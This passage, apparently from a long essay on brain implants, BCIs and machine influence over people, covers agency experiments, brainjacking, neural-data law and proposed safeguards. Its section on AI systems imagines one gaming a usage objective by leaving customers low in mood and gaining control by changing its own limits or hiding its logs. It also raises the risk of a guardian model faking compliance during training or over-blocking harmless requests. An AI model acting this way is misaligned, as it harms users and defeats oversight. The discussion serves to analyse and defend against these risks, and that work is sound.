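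Stimulating the premotor cortex, which lies further forward and helps to prepare movements, had the opposite effect. Patients' mouths and limbs moved, but the patients firmly denied it.

One explanation is that the brain predicts how a movement will feel and normally checks the prediction against signals from the body. National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* says the parietal cortex makes this prediction. Desmurget suggests that a strong current there may trigger the prediction without any movement, and the patient mistakes the prediction for movement. When the current went to the premotor cortex, the limbs moved without the usual prediction, and patients apparently missed the body's signals that they had moved.

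A later experiment, *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness of voluntary actions*, is better controlled. Patients performed a task with one hand during surgery and reported aloud how it was going. A current to either the premotor cortex or the area that receives touch signals from the body stopped the hand. Patients were usually aware of the interruption when the current went to the touch area, but they did not realise that their hand had stopped when it went to the premotor cortex. Since the hand stopped in both cases, the stopping alone can't explain why patients didn't notice it during premotor stimulation.

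The evidence on intentions is thinner. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* points out that one of Desmurget's patients had a tumour near the place that produced the urge, and the tumour may have changed how that part of the brain was organised. It also reports that magnetic pulses produced a sensation of movement when applied over motor and premotor areas, but not over the parietal cortex. This only weakly contradicts Desmurget's finding, because the pulses reached a different part of the parietal cortex and lasted half a second instead of four, and the experiment tested for a sensation rather than an intention.

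Desmurget's patients also knew that a surgeon was stimulating their brains. Someone who had the same desire at home would have less reason to suspect that an electrode had caused it. But a desire to roll one's tongue is very different from a desire to stay in a job.

### Supplying a reason

Patients sometimes give their own reasons for movements that an electrode caused. Delgado described stimulating one patient's internal capsule, a bundle of fibres deep in the brain, six times over two days. The stimulation made the patient's head turn and body move slowly to one side. The patient thought the movements were spontaneous and, when Delgado asked about them, gave sensible reasons, such as looking for slippers or having heard a noise.

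When Penfield stimulated a patient's motor cortex and a hand moved, the patient would tell him, "I didn't do that. You did." Patients who cried out said that he had pulled the sound out of them.

Penfield and Delgado stimulated different parts of the brain and produced different kinds of movement. The hand of Penfield's patient jerked during an operation, which served no purpose, so the patient could only attribute it to the surgeon. Delgado's patient turned to look at something, which people do all day and nearly always for a reason. Delgado also recognised that his patient might not have invented the explanation. The current could have caused an impression of a noise, which the patient then turned to investigate. If so, the explanation was honest and correct but incomplete, because it left out the electrode.

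A controller who wanted to stay hidden would do best to make people do ordinary things. If a device made Ines close her laptop halfway through a job application, she would probably think she had stopped because she was tired.

### Taking credit for a machine's work

The psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed in 1999 that people feel they have caused an action when they think of it just before it happens, the thought matches what happens, and they can see no other cause. A BCI can easily meet all three conditions, because the user thinks of a movement, something moves, and the user can't see the software's part in it.

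Vlek, van Acken and colleagues describe a test of this idea in *BCI and a User's Judgment of Agency* (2014). Six students wore caps that recorded their brain activity. They heard an instruction, imagined moving one hand, and saw a virtual hand make a gesture two and a half seconds after the instruction. They believed the cap was controlling the virtual hand, but they were watching films, which showed the correct gesture 90 per cent of the time. Any agency they reported was therefore illusory, as van Acken points out in *Tracking the Sense of Agency in BCI Applications* (2012). They rated their control at 5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. One student, seeing the wrong gesture, concluded, "I think I did something wrong a few times".

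In a second test, eight students rated their control at about 4.2 when the gesture resembled the movement they had imagined and 3.7 when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Those in the first test may have given higher ratings because they had watched their own brain signals on a screen while they blinked and clenched their teeth, which would have persuaded them that the equipment worked. Both tests were small pilots, and students who had just heard that they were in control may have felt they ought to say so.

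Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) used a working BCI in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*. Their 15 participants learned to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping the left or right hand. The researchers then delayed the cursor, and in some trials reversed it. People generally felt less control when the cursor departed from what the computer had read from their brains. But when the interference corrected a badly controlled movement and sent the cursor the right way, people could feel more control as the interference increased. They seem to have judged their control by the result on the screen.

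Other researchers have added fake successes to a working device. In *Mine Works Better*, people operated a robot's body by imagining movements. They rated their agency at 3.1 out of 7 when the robot responded correctly 80 per cent of the time, and at 4.6 when fake successes raised the figure to 90 per cent. In another experiment, flattering feedback helped people who had been doing badly but made better users perform worse. A copilot that quietly corrects its user's aim could have both effects, and the user would probably think the improvement came from practice.

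People sometimes suspect the software. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025), all seven users of a commercial headset felt they had only partial or low control, and one gave some of the credit to "an algorithm or an artificial intelligence". The users interviewed for *What is it like to use a BCI?* felt that they had caused the device's action when it did what they had in mind. So people may be more likely to notice software that frustrates them than software that helps. A company that wanted to steer users unnoticed could give them what they wanted most of the time and interfere only when they had no strong preference.

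People may find it harder to notice steering after they have used a device for a long time. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) describes the point at which someone stops saying "I move the robotic arm" and says "I moved my arm". This change is a sign that the device suits its user, but a user who thinks of the arm as their own has less reason to ask which part of a movement came from the software.

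### Eighty milliseconds

*Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) measured how early a machine can move someone before they stop feeling that they made the movement themselves. Twelve people tapped a touchscreen as soon as a target appeared, which normally took them about a quarter of a second. Electrodes on the forearm could bend the ring finger sooner than that, while vibrating motors on the arm hid the tingling from the electrodes. After each of 50 taps, participants rated their agency from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

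When the machine moved the finger as the target appeared, the average rating was 1.25. When it waited about 300 milliseconds, the average was 6.81, but people would have tapped by then anyway. At delays in between, people often claimed as their own taps that the machine had started. The average was 5.13 when the machine made them up to 80 milliseconds faster than usual, and 1.89 when it made them 160 milliseconds faster.

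Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to these results. If *g* is the number of milliseconds gained and *A* is the sense of agency on a scale from 0 to 1, then

*A* = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017(*g* − 77.6)))

This gives about 0.79 for no gain, 0.49 for a gain of 80 milliseconds and 0.20 for 160. The feeling of authorship fades gradually as the gain increases, but individuals differed. One participant was confident of every answer, while another often wasn't sure who had moved the finger. Some people did not notice the stimulation on taps they rated 7.

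In the second experiment, with 12 new participants, the machine moved the finger at the same moment whether people were trying to tap or relaxing. They felt significantly more agency when they were trying to tap, though less than when they moved entirely by themselves. The machine could take over the timing of an action without people noticing much, but only when they already meant to act.

Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, tested what happens when a machine moves people in ways they don't intend. Participants had to tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. A stimulator with fixed timing moved their fingers whichever light came on. The average agency rating was 3.5 out of 7 for green lights and 1.5 for red. People knew that the machine had moved them against their will, but they could rarely stop it. Three of the 12 lost interest in trying to, including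 one who said, "I would just go loose". So noticing control doesn't always help people resist it at the time, though these participants could have taken the electrodes off afterwards.

Tanaka and colleagues also built a device that waits until the person's muscle becomes active and then speeds up the contraction. It saved only about 23 milliseconds, but ratings stayed at 5.3 for green lights and 6.1 for red, because it usually did nothing when people had decided to keep still. *Sense of Agency in Closed-loop Muscle Stimulation* (Gehrke, Terfurth and Gramann, 2024) describes a system that tries to detect the decision earlier, from brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement. A better version's part in an action could be harder to notice, since it would detect when the person was about to act, but it would have to wait for the person to decide.

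People may also be less likely to notice a machine's influence when the result is good. Tajima, Nishida and colleagues (2022), in *Whose touch is this?*, distinguish "forced success", where the machine makes someone get the right answer, from "forced failure". *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding and explicit sense of agency* warns that people tend to claim good outcomes as their own, which makes their ratings of their own agency less reliable. At a demonstration in 2018, muscle stimulation helped people catch a falling marker pen. Most of them credited the machine, but UChicago News reports that a few insisted it must have been off, because they had caught the pen themselves.

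### Mania and Johnny Cash

The experiments on agency concern movements that take a fraction of a second. A change in mood or taste can last for months, and the person has no separate intention to compare it with.

In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulation made him manic. He ran up serious debts and did not think anything was wrong with him. When his doctors changed the stimulation, the mania went away, but so did most of his ability to move. They could not find a setting that avoided both problems, so he could either live in a nursing home, sane but confined to bed, or in a psychiatric hospital, able to move but manic. The doctors asked him while the stimulator was off and judged him competent to decide. He chose the psychiatric hospital and entered it under a legal commitment he had agreed to.

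While he was manic, he and his doctors disagreed about whether he was ill. With the stimulator off, he could think about both conditions, though this didn't show which man was the real one. His answer is still hard to interpret, because a man facing years in bed had a powerful reason to accept almost anything else, and once he was manic again he might be unable to reconsider. His choice does show that someone can know exactly what a device does to him and still want it.

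The Johnny Cash enthusiast described by Mantione and colleagues had an ordinary explanation for his new taste: Cash's deep voice moved him. He was pleased with the change and called himself a new and improved version of the man he had been. His doctors suspected that the stimulation had caused his new taste. Both explanations may have been right, because the stimulation may have made him able to respond to the voice. But he could not have predicted from his own explanation that he would go back to the Rolling Stones when the stimulator's battery ran out.

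### How often does personality change?

Philosophers have built a large debate on a small number of such cases. In *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2018), Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles for evidence that DBS alters personality, identity or autonomy. They found that a growing number of papers discussed such changes but very few studied them first-hand, and many of the reports described single patients. Doctors have little reason to publish a report about a patient who did not change, so case reports can show that a change is possible but not how common it is.

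Some studies of groups suggest that the changes are real, and Gilbert and his colleagues did not conclude that they are imaginary. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before and after DBS surgery. Their movement improved, but some no longer felt like themselves, and one described feeling like "an electronic doll". The interviews can't separate the effect of the current from the effects of taking less medication and adjusting to no longer being severely disabled. Serious psychiatric reactions to DBS affect only a small minority of patients.

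Some ethicists think the question hardly matters. Burwell and colleagues report the argument that chronic illness has already changed patients so much that they seldom worry about a device changing them further. Others say that a glass of wine or a holiday changes people too. One researcher thought it would be "beyond arrogant" to refuse someone a BCI because it might alter their identity. These are good reasons to let patients decide for themselves, but they are less reassuring about hidden steering, because someone who drinks a glass of wine knows about it and chose it.

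### Checks that don't rely on introspection

The most direct check is to switch the device off and see what changes. A single comparison can mislead, because moods vary from week to week. A clinic could do better by switching the device on and off in random order, without telling the patient or the assessor when it is on. Suppose there were five pairs of periods, each with one period on and one off, and the assessor tried to pick the "on" period in each pair from the patient's behaviour. The chance of getting all five right by guessing would be 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

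This works best for effects that start and stop with the current, like the taste for Johnny Cash. It would miss anything the patient had learned while the device was on. If an employer had used pleasant pulses to train Ines to avoid job advertisements, she might go on avoiding them for weeks after the pulses stopped. Switching the device off can also bring back the illness, which may be dangerous and lets everyone work out whether the device is on. It also can't undo or retest a decision someone has already made, such as lending money to a man on a train.

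Logs can show what a person cannot feel. In Kasahara's experiments, the computer recorded when it moved each finger, including on taps that people were sure were their own. An implant could similarly record every pulse and every change to its settings. Suppose Ines opened the staff newsletter 40 times and looked at vacancies 40 times, and her log showed a pleasant pulse on 38 of the times she opened the newsletter and 2 of the times she looked at vacancies. She would have good reason to suspect that somebody was steering her, even if she had never felt anything odd.

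A log of pulses doesn't show what the pulses did to the patient. In a closed-loop device, the software may stimulate because the patient is gloomy, so the log will show more pulses at gloomy times even if the pulses help. To find out what the pulses do, the clinic could have the software skip some at random and compare what happens after skipped and delivered pulses. A log is also only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. An intruder who could change the settings might also be able to change the log, unless the device sent a copy to someone independent. A company could keep an accurate log and still not let the patient read it.

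Relatives can notice changes that the patient can't. Catharine Lewis and colleagues (2015) asked people with Parkinson's disease and their carers about the year after surgery. About a fifth of the patients and more than two-fifths of the carers reported a change in the patient's mood or personality. The Dutch patient's debts would have alarmed his family whatever he said about his health.

The carers may have been wrong. They knew about the operation and may have been looking for its effects, and they also have interests of their own. Schüpbach and colleagues found that many couples came into conflict after surgery, in some cases because a patient who had depended on a spouse now wanted to live differently. A husband who says that his wife is no longer herself may have noticed a side effect, or he may miss being in charge. He could ask the clinic to compare her behaviour with the device on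 and off. But if she wanted independence only because she could walk again, switching the device off would also take away that wish, and her wish would look like a side effect.

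## Who could take control through an implant, and what stands in the way?

A clinic that switches a device on and off to see what it does is trying to help the patient, but an intruder, the manufacturer, a government or an AI system with the same access could use it for other purposes. None of them could make an electrode do more than the experimenters did. With present devices, they could hurt patients, alter their moods or withhold their treatment much more easily than they could choose what patients do.

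### Intruders

In a 2018 paper on brainjacking, Pugh and colleagues knew of no attack on a patient with deep brain stimulation and called the danger hypothetical. They doubted it would stay hypothetical for long, because there were documented attacks on insulin pumps, pacemakers and brain-computer interfaces. No confirmed attack on a patient's brain stimulator appears to have become public since.

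Pugh and colleagues argue that whether brainjacking reduces a patient's autonomy depends on what the intruder does and on what autonomy is. They distinguish decisional autonomy (making decisions based on one's own desires and plans) from practical autonomy (being able to carry those decisions out). They then describe three hypothetical patients.

Alex has deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. If a malicious stranger switches it off, Alex's plans are still his own, but he can't move well enough to carry them out. He has lost practical autonomy, as he might if someone interfered with a pacemaker. An intruder can also reduce practical autonomy by switching a treatment on. A patient who has refused stimulation for the afternoon may move better with it, but the intruder has still overruled her decision.

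Betty has deep brain stimulation (DBS) for anorexia and has begun to eat more. She now wants to stop the treatment because she sees anorexia as part of who she is, and her parents are considering taking control of the device. Suppose they do, and Betty then wants to eat and, on reflection, is glad to have that desire. Some philosophers hold that a desire is a person's own if it survives this kind of reflection, so Betty would be eating autonomously. Others hold that the history of the desire matters too, and Betty might well object to her parents having caused hers. Pugh and colleagues don't choose between these views. The second is more convincing here, because the stimulation may have caused her approval as well as her appetite. It might still be right to treat Betty against her will if she were starving and no longer competent to refuse, but doctors or a court could make that decision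 openly.

Carl's deep brain stimulation treats his Parkinson's disease but also causes hypersexual behaviour, so he uses the stimulator only at home. While Carl is in town, a stranger switches it on, and Carl sexually harasses someone. We hold drunk drivers responsible because they chose to drink, but Carl had taken care to avoid this situation, so he is more like someone whose drink was spiked. The police soon establish that someone hacked his implant. But Carl doesn't feel very different once the stimulation stops, and he begins to wonder whether any of his actions are his own.

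Pugh and colleagues suggest that the possibility of such an attack could be enough to deprive patients of freedom from domination, which even a slave with a kind master lacks. This is a very high standard, since a stranger could also cut the brakes on Carl's car, and we don't usually say the stranger dominates him. Their other worry is more specific to implants. If attacks were common and hard to detect, patients could not take responsibility for what they did, and doctors who had implanted a device to increase a patient's autonomy would have given him a reason to doubt it. A reliable record of every change to the settings would give Carl back much of what he lost, even if it couldn't prevent the next attack.

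### Manufacturers

An implant's manufacturer could take control without breaking in, because it writes the software. It also needs to be able to correct that software after surgery. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that about 465,000 pacemakers needed an update to close security holes, though it knew of no patient who had come to harm. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update. A company that could update implants remotely would close such holes sooner, but it could also change overnight what the implants did to thousands of people.

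Companies can also stop supporting a device. Second Sight abandoned its Argus II, an eye implant that gave blind people a crude form of vision, when it ran into financial trouble. More than 350 people had received the implant, and some could no longer get repairs. The Australian woman who tried to keep her seizure-prediction implant lost it after the company that made it collapsed, according to Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025).

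A company that is still in business could threaten to withdraw support, for instance to make patients accept a higher price. Patients would find it hard to leave, since changing supplier could mean another operation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that the cost of developing AI for brain data may leave the market to a few companies. Doctors who choose their patients' devices could resist by refusing to implant anything that stops working when a subscription lapses, but only while there is an alternative.

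### States

Jack Rafferty (2021) argued in the *Journal of Futures Studies* that BCIs could make totalitarian rule permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan had already suggested that brain scanning might help dictators stay in power. Rafferty added stimulation, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Devices that read the brain will reveal what people think of their government, including opinions they hide.
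2. Devices that stimulate the brain will let a government punish disloyal thoughts as they occur, or prevent them altogether.
3. Such devices will become cheap and common, and governments will be able to demand the data or force people to have them.
4. A dictatorship with these powers will never fall to a revolt or a coup, and nuclear weapons will protect it from invasion.
5. Democracies will still sometimes collapse into dictatorships.
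6. One country at a time, the whole world will therefore become totalitarian and remain so.

Rafferty's conclusion that every free country would fall requires that dictatorships never become democracies. Let *p* be the chance that a democracy collapses in a given year, and *r* the chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy. If these chances stay constant, the share of countries that are democracies settles at *r* / (*p* + *r*). With *p* at 0.5 per cent and *r* at 1 per cent, that is two-thirds. If *r* is zero, the democracies gradually disappear, with about 61 per cent of them left after 100 years and 8 per cent after 500. If dictatorships were instead ten times harder to overthrow, with *r* at 0.1 per cent, the share would still fall from two-thirds to one-sixth.

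His second premise is the weakest. He cites Delgado's 1969 book to show that devices can trigger and suppress emotions, and experiments on mice to show that they can reinforce or discourage behaviour. Delgado's stimulation made patients fly into rages and clench their fists, but it did not make any of them loyal. To make citizens loyal, a government would have to create a favourable attitude to one particular thing and maintain it whatever they later saw and heard, and no one has come close to doing this with an electrode.

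Rafferty's fallback is that the government could cause pain whenever someone had a disloyal thought. Causing pain is much easier than causing loyalty, but this version relies heavily on the first premise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that present systems can't read arbitrary thoughts. A decoder trained on hours of a person's brain scans could only paraphrase the words the person had in mind, and such systems need a good deal of cooperation from the user. If the pain often came at the wrong moment, citizens couldn't learn which thoughts to avoid, but they might still be terrified. Earlier dictatorships frightened people with informers who were often wrong, and a government that doesn't mind hurting innocent people can use a very inaccurate device.

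Somebody would also have to run the system. Rafferty expects party officials to have implants too, but whoever held the controls could still seize power. That possibility is a reason to doubt that one dictator would last, but a much weaker reason to expect freedom to return, because the new ruler would inherit an obedient population.

Rafferty supports the third premise by pointing to companies developing cheap devices and to a forecast that annual sales would rise from $1.36 billion in 2019 to $3.85 billion by 2027. (He calls this growth of 283 per cent, but it is 183 per cent.) The forecast includes removable headsets, so it is poor evidence that whole populations will have electrodes in their brains.

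He considers several defences and is not very confident in any of them. Countries could ban or stigmatise devices with no medical purpose, though governments tend to drop such protections in a crisis. Companies could offer consumers good devices that only read the brain, but these would still allow surveillance. Rebels could disable implants with an electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack. That would free people from the government, but it would also stop treatment for anyone who needed it, and other intruders could exploit any weakness that let the rebels in.

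### An AI system

An AI system's owner could give it access to an implant, or it could break in as a human would. To steer the patient, it would need to change the stimulation and observe the results. It would also need a goal that the patient's behaviour could help or hinder, but that goal would not have to be power over people.

Suppose a company sells a device that improves mood and uses an AI system to increase how many hours people use it. The system is allowed to adjust the stimulation of 100,000 customers. It tries small changes and keeps the ones that increase use. After some months, it finds that people use the device more if it leaves them slightly low in the early evening, because they then turn it up. Nobody at the company thought of this. AI researchers call this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated objective in a way its designers didn't intend. Bhattacharjee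 and colleagues fear that a system connected to the brain might learn to nudge moods and choices like this, and that users would not notice the effects or would explain them away.

The company could discover the problem by comparing customers' evening moods with and without the new settings. If it looked only at hours of use, it would conclude that the product had improved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe another fault that would be easy to miss. As sensors wear out, a model may fill in the missing signals to keep the device working, until the device responds more to the model's estimates than to the user's brain activity.

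This would give the system influence over one habit. To gain lasting control, it would have to produce many different actions and keep people from correcting it, for example by changing its own limits or hiding the record of what it had done. Today's adaptive stimulators, which only adjust a current within limits a clinician sets, are very far from being able to do this.

### What the law covers

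Many of the new laws about the brain protect the information a device collects from it, but fewer deal with what a device does to the brain.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Reading the brain or altering it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Has applied since February 2025 | Both, if an AI system manipulates people in a seriously harmful way |
| UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology | Adopted in 2025, not binding | Both |
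| Chile's constitution | Amended in 2021 | Both |
| Consumer privacy laws in Colorado, California and other US states | In force in several states | Reading |
| California's Assembly Bill 1883, on workplaces | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in January 2027 | Reading |
| MIND Act, a US federal bill | Introduced in September 2025 | Neither directly; it would order a study of neural data |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Recital 29, which helps explain the ban, says that machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier. It adds that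 a company can break the rule without intending to cause significant harm.

If Ines's employer used an AI system to lower her mood and keep her in a job that was making her ill, the ban would probably apply. A company that tilted a robotic arm slightly towards its own drinks might escape the ban, because a customer who gets the wrong drink has not suffered significant harm. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would offer little protection from the kind of government Rafferty fears. It also doesn't cover an intruder who changes the settings without using AI, though ordinary laws against hacking and assault would apply.

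UNESCO's recommendation covers devices that modulate the nervous system as well as those that measure it. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive. What Does It Mean For India?* (2026) explains that the recommendation asks governments to act within their own legal systems but doesn't bind them. India's data protection law, for instance, has no special category for neural data. The article also questions how meaningful users' consent is. Someone who buys earbuds that record brain signals may agree to the recording but not to the company inferring her mood from it, and she can't foresee what later software will be able to infer.

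An amendment to Chile's constitution requires the law to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 the country's Supreme Court ruled on a complaint by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment. The American company Emotiv had sold him a headset that records brain activity through the scalp. He could not export his recordings without a paid licence, and Emotiv kept anonymised data for research. The court ordered the company to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the device. Because the headset only records brain activity, the ruling does not settle how a Chilean court would treat a company that altered someone's brain activity without permission.

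Colorado was the first US state to pass a law protecting neural data. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* quotes a definition in the law that covers biological data, including neural data, that someone uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". A company that used brain recordings only to judge customers' moods, not to identify them, might therefore argue that the law didn't apply. California's law has no such condition. Khattar (2024) writes in *Neural Data and Consumer Privacy* that it lets people see and delete their neural data and restrict its sharing. Connecticut and Montana have since passed their own laws, according to Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy*.

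International Business Times' *California Enacts Law To Protect Brain Data* reports that a campaign group that co-sponsored California's law said it applied to devices that record or alter nervous system activity. But the rights it gives people concern data. If a company's device made Ines miserable, she could demand a copy of her recordings and have them deleted, but the law would not entitle her to have the stimulation changed.

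Even as privacy laws, these measures have gaps. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, objects that many of the definitions cover only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). They would miss a wristband that reads electrical signals from the forearm muscles. He also argues that companies can learn a great deal about people's minds from data that isn't neural. California's law excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, such as typing speed.

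The state's new workplace law partly closes that gap. It forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or to recognise or predict their emotional states. Typing speed does not count as neural data, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *California Bill Would Bar AI Tools From Reading Workers’ Brain Data* (2026). An employer who used AI to infer a worker's mood from typing speed could still break the rule about emotions. But the law allows tools used to ensure safety, and an employer could claim that a headband that detects tiredness is one of them. The maximum civil penalty is $500 per violation, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a separate bill that would have restricted the sale of sensitive personal information, according to National Law Review's *California Closes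 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026).

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, but only case by case, and that it can't directly regulate medical devices. The MIND Act would have the FTC study how to govern neural data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its rules matter more for people with implants than most privacy laws because they deal with what a device does. Since 2023, companies seeking approval for a connected medical device have had to show how they will find and fix security weaknesses.

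Regulators could instead focus on what people do with brain data, whatever its source. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) recommends this to protect basic research. It could also help prevent manipulation. A rule against exploiting someone's distress to sell them something could apply whether a company detected the distress with an implant or inferred it from typing.

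### Would new rights add anything?

Neurorights are proposed or enacted legal rights that protect the brain and mind from intrusion and alteration. In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty would let people use or refuse neurotechnology, and psychological continuity would protect their sense of being the same person over time.

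Critics reply that people already have most of these rights. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, in *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance* (2022), accepts that the mind needs legal protection but objects to adding poorly defined rights when existing ones, such as freedom of thought, could protect it. A long list of overlapping rights can weaken all of them, and a government that introduces a right to mental privacy may seem to imply that people lacked it before. The Chilean judgment gives the critics some support, because the court relied on the older right to privacy as well as the guarantee that the amendment had expanded. It might have reached the same result without the amendment.

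Defenders answer that a general right is of little use until someone says what it covers. Ienca and Andorno compare neurotechnology with genetics. People already had rights to privacy and equality when scientists learned to read genes, but governments still agreed on specific declarations about genetic data. Courts have also applied freedom of thought rarely and narrowly, so it is unclear whether it would protect a mood or an urge.

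Both sides could accept a law that set out exactly what companies and officials may not do to a person's brain, whether or not these protections were called a new right. A rule that nobody may change an implant's settings without the patient's permission, except in an emergency, would help Carl more than a declaration that he has a right to psychological continuity.

### Giving the software a duty of loyalty

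A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another person's interests, such as a trustee or a lawyer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to extend this duty to AI that interprets brain signals. They focus mainly on brain foundation models, which developers train on large collections of brain recordings and then adapt to many tasks. Users of such a model can't see how it interprets their signals, and it may act within milliseconds, so they have to trust it much as a client trusts a lawyer.

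One proposed safeguard is a set of duties to the user: loyalty, care and confidentiality. Loyalty would mean putting the user's welfare before profit and disclosing conflicts of interest. Care would require thorough testing and monitoring, and support for the user's ability to make informed decisions. Confidentiality would mean exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only with the user's informed consent.

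Developers would build this with two models. The first interprets the brain signals and proposes an action. The second, a guardian, checks each proposal against written principles and blocks any that break them. Experts would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated cases, and it could also learn from examples of how doctors and lawyers handle sensitive information. The developers would confine both models to a restricted part of the computer so that neither could send data out without authorisation. They would also need to check the chips, which may come from several suppliers, because a compromised chip could leak data or bias the results.

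Suppose a paralysed man uses the system to move a robotic arm. His brain begins to prepare a movement before he is aware of deciding to move. The guardian would let the first model use this early activity to make the arm more responsive, but not to start the movement before he consciously intended it. The system would also compare its predictions with what he then did, and recalibrate itself if the two began to differ.

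Testers would try to trick the guardian into serving somebody else. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that the software can't break a few critical rules, such as a ban on sharing raw brain data. Independent reviewers would look for subtle steering that automatic checks had missed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also draft a law that would make any business handling neural data a fiduciary. The business would have to test for manipulation as well as protect the data, so the law would address altering the brain more directly than California's does.

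They acknowledge that a guardian might learn to satisfy the experts during training and behave differently afterwards, meet a situation nobody had foreseen, or become so cautious that it blocked harmless requests. It would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose the first model proposes something disloyal once in 1,000 decisions, and the guardian misses one in 100 of these. If the two fail independently, one decision in 100,000 is disloyal and gets through. A device that makes ten decisions a second for 16 hours makes 576,000 a day, so the guardian would miss about six disloyal decisions daily. If developers trained both models on similar data, the models might share blind spots, and the number would be higher.

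A harder problem is deciding what the user's interests are. The patient on setting C, who felt marvellous and lent her savings to a man on a train, would want a loyal device to leave the setting alone. The device would fail to protect her if it obeyed, but it would be managing her life if it overruled her. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest letting users overrule the AI. That is right for most decisions, but it doesn't help when the device has impaired the judgement the user needs to overrule it.

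The company also has its own interests. In 2019 the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised an earlier proposal to make online platforms "information fiduciaries", partly because directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit when users lose. To address this conflict, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest companies whose charters commit them to users' interests, or independent trusts that hold the brain data. A trust could refuse to hand over data for advertising, but it would have less power over a company that wrote both the guardian and its principles and could change them in an update.

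### Limits built into the device

Some protections work even if the software can't identify what is in a person's interests. An engineer can build a circuit that can't deliver more than a certain current, whatever command the software sends. The same limit would apply whether the command came from an intruder, a faulty update or an AI system.

A limit on current is not enough, however, because moving the stimulation by a few millimetres can cause despair instead of relief. A safer device would also restrict which contacts it could use and how quickly its settings could change, and only someone physically present could alter those restrictions. This would slow down an attacker, but also a doctor treating an unconscious patient in a hospital far from home. One compromise is to let any hospital switch the device to a safe setting, but allow only the patient's own clinic to make other changes.

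Patients should also hold an off switch that no one can disable remotely. Switching off stimulation may leave a person with severe Parkinson's disease unable to move, so a second button could restore the last settings that the patient and clinic had agreed on. Alex could use it if a stranger interfered with his treatment. Carl would instead need a lock that stopped anyone else from starting the stimulation.

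The patient on setting C would not want to press the switch, but she could agree in advance that her device will return to setting B for a day each month, when she will decide whether to go back to C. She might resent this when the day came, but she would be deciding in a state she had chosen for the purpose.

These limits work because the device's designers want them to. A government that ordered its own implants could leave out the switch, raise the maximum current and exempt itself from privacy laws. The most important protection against such a government is that people can refuse the operation.

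## Can machines direct people without entering the body?

Someone who refuses an implant may still follow the route on her phone, send messages a chatbot wrote and accept whatever jobs an app offers her. In this wider sense of integration, people act through machines or on their advice without anything entering the body. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week.

### Fitting people to tools

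In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner thought that large technical systems often lead people to adjust their goals to suit the tools they already have. This reverses the order we usually assume, in which people choose a goal and then look for a tool. Winner called it reverse adaptation. Suppose a school buys software that can mark multiple-choice tests but not essays. Teachers set more tests because the marking is easy, and after some years the school thinks of a good pupil as one who does well in tests, although nobody decided that essays were unimportant.

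The software in this example has no aim, and its makers may never have thought about essays, so it influences the school for years without anyone controlling the teachers. The influence is hard to notice because people whose goals have changed will judge the tool by their new goals. Winner suggested that people should sometimes disconnect a technology to find out how they have come to depend on it. Disconnecting it, like switching off a brain stimulator, would miss habits that outlast the device, since teachers who had spent years writing tests would probably go on writing them for a while.

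Winner's systems change whole institutions slowly. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung described a faster and more personal kind of influence, the "hypernudge". An ordinary nudge presents options in a way that makes people more likely to pick one of them, without forbidding the others or making them much more expensive. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges every customer in the same way. In a hypernudge, software uses data about each person to arrange that person's options, and rearranges them as the person responds. It also sends the responses to its designer and uses them to adjust other people's options. If Ines's employer revised her news feed each time she looked at a vacancy, that would be a hypernudge.

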